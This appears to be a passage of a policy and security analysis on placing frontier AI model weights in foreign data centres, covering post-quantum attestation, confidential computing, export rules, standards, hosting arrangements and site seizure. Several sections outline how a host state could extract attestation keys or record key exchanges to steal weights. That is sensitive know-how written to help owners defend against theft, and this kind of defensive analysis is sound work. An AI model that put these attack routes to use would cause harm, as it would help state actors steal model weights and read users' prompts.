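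However, a forged signature can't reveal anything retrospectively, and forgeries stop working once the key-release service stops accepting P-256. Until Intel offers a stronger signature, the owner can require a second signature, made with the post-quantum standard ML-DSA, from its own hardware, such as the sealed enclosure described in the previous section.

#### Key exchange

Protecting the key exchange is more urgent because the host can record traffic and decrypt it later. If each of the 104 servers restarts once a month, the host can record 1,248 replies from the key-release service in a year. Breaking the encryption on any one of them reveals the data key, which decrypts the stored weights. Sending the weights over a temporary connection would avoid storing that file, but the host could record that connection too and decrypt the recording if it broke the key exchange.

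The usual remedy combines an old method with a new one. The loader and the service agree on one secret, k₁, using an elliptic curve and another, k₂, using the post-quantum standard ML-KEM. They then derive the working key from both:

K = H(k₁, k₂)

An attacker needs both secrets to calculate K. Valsorda notes that the NSA, which used to oppose such hybrids, now accepts the most widely available one. If the 256-bit curves are broken, the hybrid is only as strong as ML-KEM.

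There is also some doubt about ML-KEM. In the same week, Anthropic published separate research on the mathematics behind it and ML-DSA. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, reports that the research breaks neither standard in practice but left Anthropic "somewhat less confident" in their long-term security. NIST (2026), which publishes the standards, assessed the work and remains confident in them. Valsorda calls the result completely theoretical and finds it reassuring that determined AI-assisted research found nothing worse. ML-KEM is still the better choice for a new deployment, but an owner can't be sure that a file encrypted today will stay secret for decades.

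#### Symmetric encryption

The weights file is encrypted with AES, a symmetric cipher, which uses the same key to encrypt and decrypt. The post-quantum standards that Anthropic and OpenAI recommend replace key exchange and signatures, not AES, and the NSA's list concerns those functions too. The announcement therefore gives no reason to think that AES is weak, but no assurance that it is secure either. In July, Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) had described a new attack on a version of AES with fewer rounds of scrambling than the standard, but the attack affects no system in use.

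#### How far the chip makers have moved

The standards for post-quantum attestation are ahead of the hardware. SPDM, the protocol a confidential VM uses to set up its encrypted link to the GPU, gained post-quantum algorithms in 2025. The second version of Caliptra, an open design for a chip's root of trust backed by AMD, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA, supports the post-quantum signature scheme ML-DSA. But the attestations of TDX, SEV-SNP and NVIDIA's H100 were designed around elliptic curves. Gu and colleagues describe how NVIDIA burns each GPU's identity key into the chip during manufacture, so a software update may not be able to give an installed GPU a post-quantum identity.

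Key delivery can change sooner because the owner writes the software at both ends. Since 2025, AWS's key service has accepted connections that use ML-KEM. According to Otto, new purchases for US national security systems must use quantum-resistant algorithms from 1 January 2027. This requirement gives the chip makers a commercial reason to hurry. An owner buying servers now should ask for a date by which every signature in the attestation chain, up to the maker's root certificate, will be post-quantum.

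None of this protects key deliveries that the host has already recorded. If the owner sent them using a 256-bit elliptic curve, it should assume that a well-funded state may eventually read the weights, and switch to a post-quantum exchange before sending its next model. The harm from losing the old weights may shrink as better models appear, but users' prompts can stay sensitive. For example, a recorded conversation that names a newspaper's source can still endanger that person ten years later.

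## Deciding whether to place a model in a given country

A model owner can keep the weights in its own country and sell answers over the internet, so placing a copy abroad is a choice. Governments of both exporting and host countries are encouraging it. The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 promotes exports of the "full AI technology stack" to allied countries, and Executive Order 14320 created a programme in which companies offer hardware, models, security and applications as one package. elsiejang1 expects this to produce data centres run by American cloud firms in partner countries. Host countries want AI to run within their borders. In the United Arab Emirates, for example, rules that keep data in the country are spreading across government, healthcare and finance, according to tbreak's *OpenAI UAE inference residency is live*.

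### What the official terms cover

The American AI export programme screens companies for ties to America's adversaries but examines the host government much less closely. The International Trade Administration's *American AI Exports Program; Call for Proposals for Pre-Set Consortia* (2026) requires a group of companies to describe its security measures and explain who will build, own and operate the system. Officials then consider whether the measures fit American standards, such as the NIST Cybersecurity Framework and NIST's SP 800-53B list of security controls, or comparable ones. No member, subcontractor or local partner may come from a "country of concern" or be controlled by one. Americans must normally own at least 51% of the company behind a closed model.

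An Emirati or Indian company can pass this test even if its own government can give it orders. In exceptional cases, a foreign company can supply most of the hardware layer for its home country. Applicants don't have to name the local firms that install and maintain the equipment, unless officials need the names to calculate the American share of the hardware. Those firms employ the people a host government could most easily compel. The eligibility rules and selection criteria don't cover where the weights are stored or who holds their key.

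American export controls have a similar focus. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), in force since 19 November, restricts chip exports to foreign data centres that rent large amounts of computing power to companies from China and other countries under US arms embargoes. It also formally repeals the *AI Diffusion Rule*, which included a control on exports of model weights but never took effect in practice. A model owner can therefore infer little from a data centre's chip licence about whether model weights would be safe there.

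The published terms for the large campus in Abu Dhabi also focus on chips. The National (2025) reported that the US commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, wrote in May 2025 that such data centres would need American-approved operators and cloud providers. The UAE Embassy, in *The UAE-US AI & Advanced Tech Partnership*, lists two further safeguards. One is a 2024 agreement between Microsoft and the Emirati company G42 that sets binding standards on cybersecurity, export controls and data protection. The other is a system, which G42 is piloting, that tracks every workload on its machines so that American officials can check who is using the chips.

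That system might catch a Chinese company renting Emirati chips under a false name, but it might miss someone at the data centre stealing a model, because the thief could run the copy on other chips.

None of these terms determines whether the campus will hold frontier weights. When Microsoft and G42 announced their partnership, they had not decided how to protect weights. Free Malaysia Today's *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024) reports that Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, thought encryption for weights in use was at least a year away. Microsoft was also considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate area inside the data centre.

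OpenAI, however, already runs closed models in the UAE. In October 2026, its page *Data residency and inference residency for ChatGPT* listed GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna as available on GPUs there. The weights have to be in those GPUs' memory while the models run. OpenAI doesn't name the building, so the models may or may not be on the campus. The list changes often. In August, OpenAI offered only GPT-5.2 in the UAE, although the GPT-5.6 family was already available elsewhere. Another version of the page lists the whole GPT-5.6 family.

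In its 2025 security principles for foreign projects, OpenAI promised that nobody would access its models without its direct approval. It also warned that some advanced models may carry risks "incompatible with certain deployment environments", but did not say which models or environments.

### Three premises behind the case for confidential inference

elsiejang1 argues that exporting weights to such places would require the architecture that Pattern Labs and Anthropic described, because it already assumes a hostile service provider. To show that an order to local people would fail, the argument needs three premises:

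1. Nobody at the host can read the weights through the software they control.
2. The hardware keeps its secrets from the people who possess it.
3. Nobody who can release the decryption key is within the host government's reach.

The first premise is mostly true of a careful installation on processors and GPUs with confidential modes. Flaws in the isolation can still make it false, and it is false if the owner also uses accelerators that leave the weights readable.

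The second is false for the servers on sale today, as the attacks on server memory showed.

An owner can make the third premise true by keeping its key-release service and approvers in other countries and giving its local subsidiary no power over either. While the second premise is false, however, a host with a stolen attestation key can still get the key that decrypts the weights without reaching any of the approvers.

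The argument therefore shows that confidential inference is necessary for running a copy of the model in a building the owner doesn't trust, but not that it is sufficient. elsiejang1 doesn't claim that it is, and warns that a chip's confidential mode is not the same as robust security for high-stakes deployments. The owner can also avoid the need for confidential inference by not sending the weights.

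Better hardware could eventually make the second premise true. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, proposes dedicated hardware modules to hold a model's weights where a TEE isn't secure enough, but an owner deciding now can't rely on these modules.

### What the standards ask for

The strictest published standard describes a building very unlike a commercial data centre. In March 2026, Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, set out a first draft of what RAND's highest security level would require. Their attacker has the equivalent of 1,000 experts, several years and up to $1 billion. Among the main requirements are:

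- **Network:** The protected network has no connection to any outside network. Weights stay in isolated "weight enclaves", each inside a single building, with a physical limit on how fast data can leave.
- **Software:** Only tested and signed code can run where the weights are.
- **Staff:** Two people with the highest internal clearance must be present in protected areas. Everyone else, including suppliers, needs an escort.
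- **Building:** Construction follows American rules for rooms that hold classified intelligence, including shielding against radio leaks.
- **Accelerators:** The chips protect themselves against tampering and can deny the host access without relying on its software.

Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that current accelerators fall short of the last requirement. Blackwell's memory isolation, for example, depends on the CPU's TEE.

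A foreign data centre that serves customers over the internet could not meet this draft's requirements, because its protected network would need an outside connection. The draft is mainly for AI companies that use their most capable models internally to automate research. It supports keeping those models at home and is less useful as a specification for a foreign data centre.

The paper also leaves open whether a private company can vet staff well enough without government help. An American company could ask for that help in the United States, but in a host country, the government best able to vet local staff is the one the company is worried about. Even at home, current best practice doesn't reach Security Level 5 (SL5), according to the Institute for Security and Technology's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*.

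NIST's draft SP 800-239, *AI Data Center Security Analysis* (Guo and Tomlinson, 2026), addresses a situation closer to an ordinary commercial service. It describes a three-way "trust dilemma" between users, model owners and data centre operators, and recommends confidential computing as one way to manage it. But it covers only the computing environment, leaving the building, the staff and the supply chain to separate work, and those are the parts a host government could most easily exploit. Its statement that confidential computing isolates data from the operator is accurate if the operator attacks through software, but too strong if the operator can fit a recording device to the memory.

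The draft also advises operators to log users' prompts and the model's answers to detect attempts to imitate the model. A host that followed this advice in the usual way could read every prompt. An owner that wants to detect imitation without exposing prompts to the host has to keep the logs inside the TEE or encrypt them with a key the host doesn't have.

RAND's SL3 is easier to reach than SL5 but doesn't protect against staff acting under state orders. RAND's general advice to keep weights on a small number of closely monitored systems still applies, and each foreign site makes it harder to follow.

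The export programme requires much less security than SL5, even though both draw on the same NIST catalogue of controls. The SL5 draft adds requirements to that catalogue, while the programme accepts an existing baseline or something comparable. An approved export package could therefore be far too weak to protect frontier weights. Guo and Tomlinson say that there are no established standards specifically for AI data centre security yet, so the owner has to set its own conditions.

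### Three buildings

The table applies one checklist to three common arrangements. In each, the owner uses confidential CPUs and GPUs and keeps its key-release service and approvers abroad.

| | American cloud region with local staff | Data centre of a state-linked local firm | Customer's own building |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Compelled person | A technician, or the cloud company's local subsidiary | The whole firm, perhaps without a formal order | The customer's administrator, unless the customer is the state itself |
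| Strongest move | Extract a server's attestation key during a "repair" | Prepare a server in advance and run the model on it | Take a server apart with no time limit |
| Main barrier | Access rules and records that head office controls | Foreign inspectors, seals and enclosures that erase keys | A sealed enclosure, and short leases from the owner |
| Remaining gap | One order can cover all the local staff | The state can expel the inspectors | Nobody from outside is watching |
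| Evidence of a breach | An unexplained outage, or a key released to a server under repair | A broken seal, a silent server or a refused visit | Possibly none until the copy appears elsewhere |

#### An American cloud region

The cloud company's head office can make a secret attack harder by requiring two people to open a server, sending camera footage abroad and keeping its own inventory of parts. American export rules give it another reason to do so. According to Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* (2025), Microsoft had to meet cybersecurity and physical-security requirements to get its licence for NVIDIA chips in the UAE.

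Replacing a faulty memory module would be a good cover for an attack, because a technician has to shut down the server and handle the same connection that an interposer uses. If a server is offline for forty minutes for a memory repair, that is enough time for the published attacks. The model's owner could have the server inspected before it gets a key again, and could also compare every key release with the cloud company's repair records.

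If the local staff are all under the same order, they can write a false ticket and supply a convincing broken module. The owner should ask whether footage and door records reach head office automatically or local staff choose what to send. With automatic records and foreign inspections, this arrangement is reasonable for a model whose loss the owner could survive, but it is still risky for the newest model.

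The cloud company itself remains under American law, which may matter more to the customer than the host government's powers do.

#### A state-linked data centre

The same records are much less useful when the firm that keeps them is working with the attacker. The firm can replace camera footage, and it doesn't have to hurry. State engineers could practise for months on the same model of server before attacking one on the owner's approved list.

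Evidence is useful here only if it comes from people or devices that the owner controls, such as its own inspectors and sealed enclosures. Because the state can expel the inspectors, an owner without a tested enclosure should place a model in the country only if it can accept losing the model.

Some sites fall between the first two columns. At Stargate UAE, for example, the plan was for American companies to operate a cluster that G42 built. Security at such a site depends on who can enter the server room and open a machine, and the operating contract may not make this clear. A model's owner should ask for a list of everyone who can, including maintenance contractors' staff.

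#### The customer's own building

A bank or ministry that hosts the model on its own premises already knows its own prompts, so they don't need to be kept secret from the host. The installation may also be small enough for the owner to inspect every server.

The customer can examine the machines running the model whenever it likes, and no other company's staff are there to notice. If the customer is an intelligence service, the government can get access without compelling anyone.

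Customers with the most secret work may also forbid any connection to the outside. The owner then can't check attestations or renew a lease from abroad, and the key has to be kept inside the building. The third premise is therefore false from the start. The owner should treat such a sale as giving the customer a copy of the weights, and set the price and choose the model accordingly.

### Four alternatives

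An owner can avoid some of these risks by changing what it sends or who looks after it. The delays in the table are for a customer in Abu Dhabi and a data centre in Frankfurt.

| Alternative | Extra delay | Extra cost | Political acceptability | What the host government could still get |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Serve from abroad | About 0.1 seconds per request | None for a new site | Poor where rules require local processing | Recorded traffic and the model's answers |
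| Place only weaker models locally | None | Local servers, and less capable answers | Good if the gap is small | The weaker models |
| Use only foreign staff | None | At least 11 people for each site | Poor, since it offers few local jobs | The weights, if it seizes the site |
| Keep part of the model elsewhere | About 0.1 seconds per token | Two sites and specialised software | Mixed, because the service still depends on another country | The local part of the weights |

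#### Serving from abroad

Light travels through optical fibre at about 200,000 kilometres per second. Abu Dhabi and Frankfurt are about 4,800 kilometres apart, so a round trip takes at least 0.048 seconds. Cables don't run straight and equipment adds delays, so 0.1 seconds is a reasonable estimate. A 500-token answer at 50 tokens per second takes ten seconds, so the distance makes it about 1% slower. An AI agent that makes 200 requests one after another would lose 20 seconds.

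Many customers already accept local storage without a guarantee that the model runs locally too. OpenAI offers local storage in ten regions but guarantees local GPU processing in only three: the United States, Europe and the UAE. The other seven are Australia, Britain, Canada, India, Japan, Singapore and South Korea. Local authorities may still be able to demand the stored conversations.

Serving a model from abroad keeps its weights out of the local government's reach, so the objections to doing so are usually political. A ministry may be unwilling to send its documents to another jurisdiction, or to depend on a service that a foreign government could cut off.

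#### Weaker models

Running a weaker or older model locally avoids the delay and limits what the owner can lose. At the extreme, the owner can offer a model whose weights are already public. Nobody has a reason to steal those weights, though the prompts still need protection. Oracle's *OpenAI gpt-oss Models Available on B200 Dedicated AI Clusters in Abu Dhabi* (2026) describes such a service.

For a closed model, the owner can compare the extra yearly profit from a local copy, B, with the expected cost of theft. If p is the yearly chance of theft and L is the loss it would cause, local placement makes financial sense only if

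B > pL

Suppose, using invented figures, that B is $200 million and p is 5%. The owner can then accept a loss of up to $4 billion. If theft of the newest model would cost the owner $10 billion, the expected yearly loss is $500 million, which is more than B, so the owner should keep the model at home. An older model worth $1 billion has an expected yearly loss of $50 million, which is less than B, so the owner could send it abroad. Models also lose value as better ones appear, which is a reason to wait several months before sending each new one abroad.

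The formula covers only the owner's financial gains and losses. A thief could also remove the model's safety measures and use it to harm people who have no part in the decision. If a model could give serious help to someone making a biological weapon, for example, the owner should not send it abroad, even if doing so makes financial sense. A "weaker" model must therefore be one that lacks such abilities, and an older model that has them is still unsuitable.

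The owner can combine this option with serving from abroad. A ministry could use the local model for confidential documents and the stronger model hosted abroad for everything else. This would suit most customers who can't accept a service run entirely from abroad.

#### Foreign staff

Keeping two people in the server room at all times takes 17,520 working hours a year. At 1,700 hours per person, that requires 11 people, not counting specialists or managers. Assuming each person costs $300,000 a year, the total would be $3.3 million a year, which is affordable for a site with a hundred AI servers.

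Foreign staff are harder for the host government to recruit secretly than local staff, but they depend on it for visas and physical safety. Local people would probably still supply the power and guard the perimeter, and the government could send in police to remove the foreign staff within minutes. Foreign staff are most useful as witnesses. Confidential inference is still necessary because one of them might take a bribe.

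Host governments often want AI projects to train and employ their own citizens. They may also see a facility staffed by Americans as a way for the American government to reach their data. They might accept staff from a third country more readily.

#### Splitting the model

An owner could put most of a model's layers in the host country and keep the last few at home. Each new token depends on the one before, so the data would have to cross the border and return for every token. At 0.1 seconds per round trip, a 500-token answer that would otherwise take ten seconds would take 60.

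The protection is also uncertain. Someone who stole most of the layers might train replacements for the rest using the model's answers, for much less than it would cost to build the whole model. Keeping more layers at home reduces that risk but leaves little reason to have a local site. Serving the whole model from outside the country is faster and protects it better than splitting it.

### Losing the site

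A TEE cannot stop an attacker from destroying or occupying the building. In March 2026, Iranian missiles and drones damaged two Amazon data centres in the UAE, and a month later Iran's armed forces released a video naming Stargate as a target. *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre* (Stan, 2026) reports that the Amazon services were still disrupted in September. By then, according to Reuters, planners were replacing the ten-square-mile campus with smaller sites across the country. They were discussing underground buildings, blast-resistant concrete and air defences, and putting the most sensitive military work inside mountains. Reuters relied on six unnamed people and could not establish whether anyone had approved the plan or how it would affect the cost and schedule.

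A missile that destroys the servers ends the service but probably doesn't reveal the weights. Seizure is more dangerous to the weights because the machines may still be running. Whoever takes the building can keep the power on, bring in specialists and attack the hardware for months.

The owner needs to decide in advance how it will respond if it loses control of a site. It should immediately stop releasing keys there and remove the site's processors from every approved list, so that stolen attestation keys are useless elsewhere. It should assume the weights are lost unless it can confirm the servers shut down before anyone could attack them.

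Staff could cut the power as they leave, which would clear the decrypted weights from memory, but compelled staff might not. With a short lease, the loader would erase the weights automatically if the lease weren't renewed, but a damaged undersea cable could then shut down the service too, perhaps during a war in which hospitals and ministries need it. A lease of several days keeps the service available but gives an occupier more time to work on running machines. The owner and the customer should agree on the lease's length before the model arrives.

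If a campus is split into ten equal sites, losing one removes only a tenth of the capacity. But there are then ten server rooms to guard, and keeping two foreign staff in each at all times would take more than 100 people. One order from the host government could still apply to all ten sites. Air defences and military construction might also make inspections harder, because foreign visitors would need the armed forces' permission to enter.

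Spare capacity in another country protects the service against both missiles and seizure. Customers who require local processing would have to decide beforehand whether to let their prompts leave the country in an emergency. If they refuse, they lose service when the local sites stop running.
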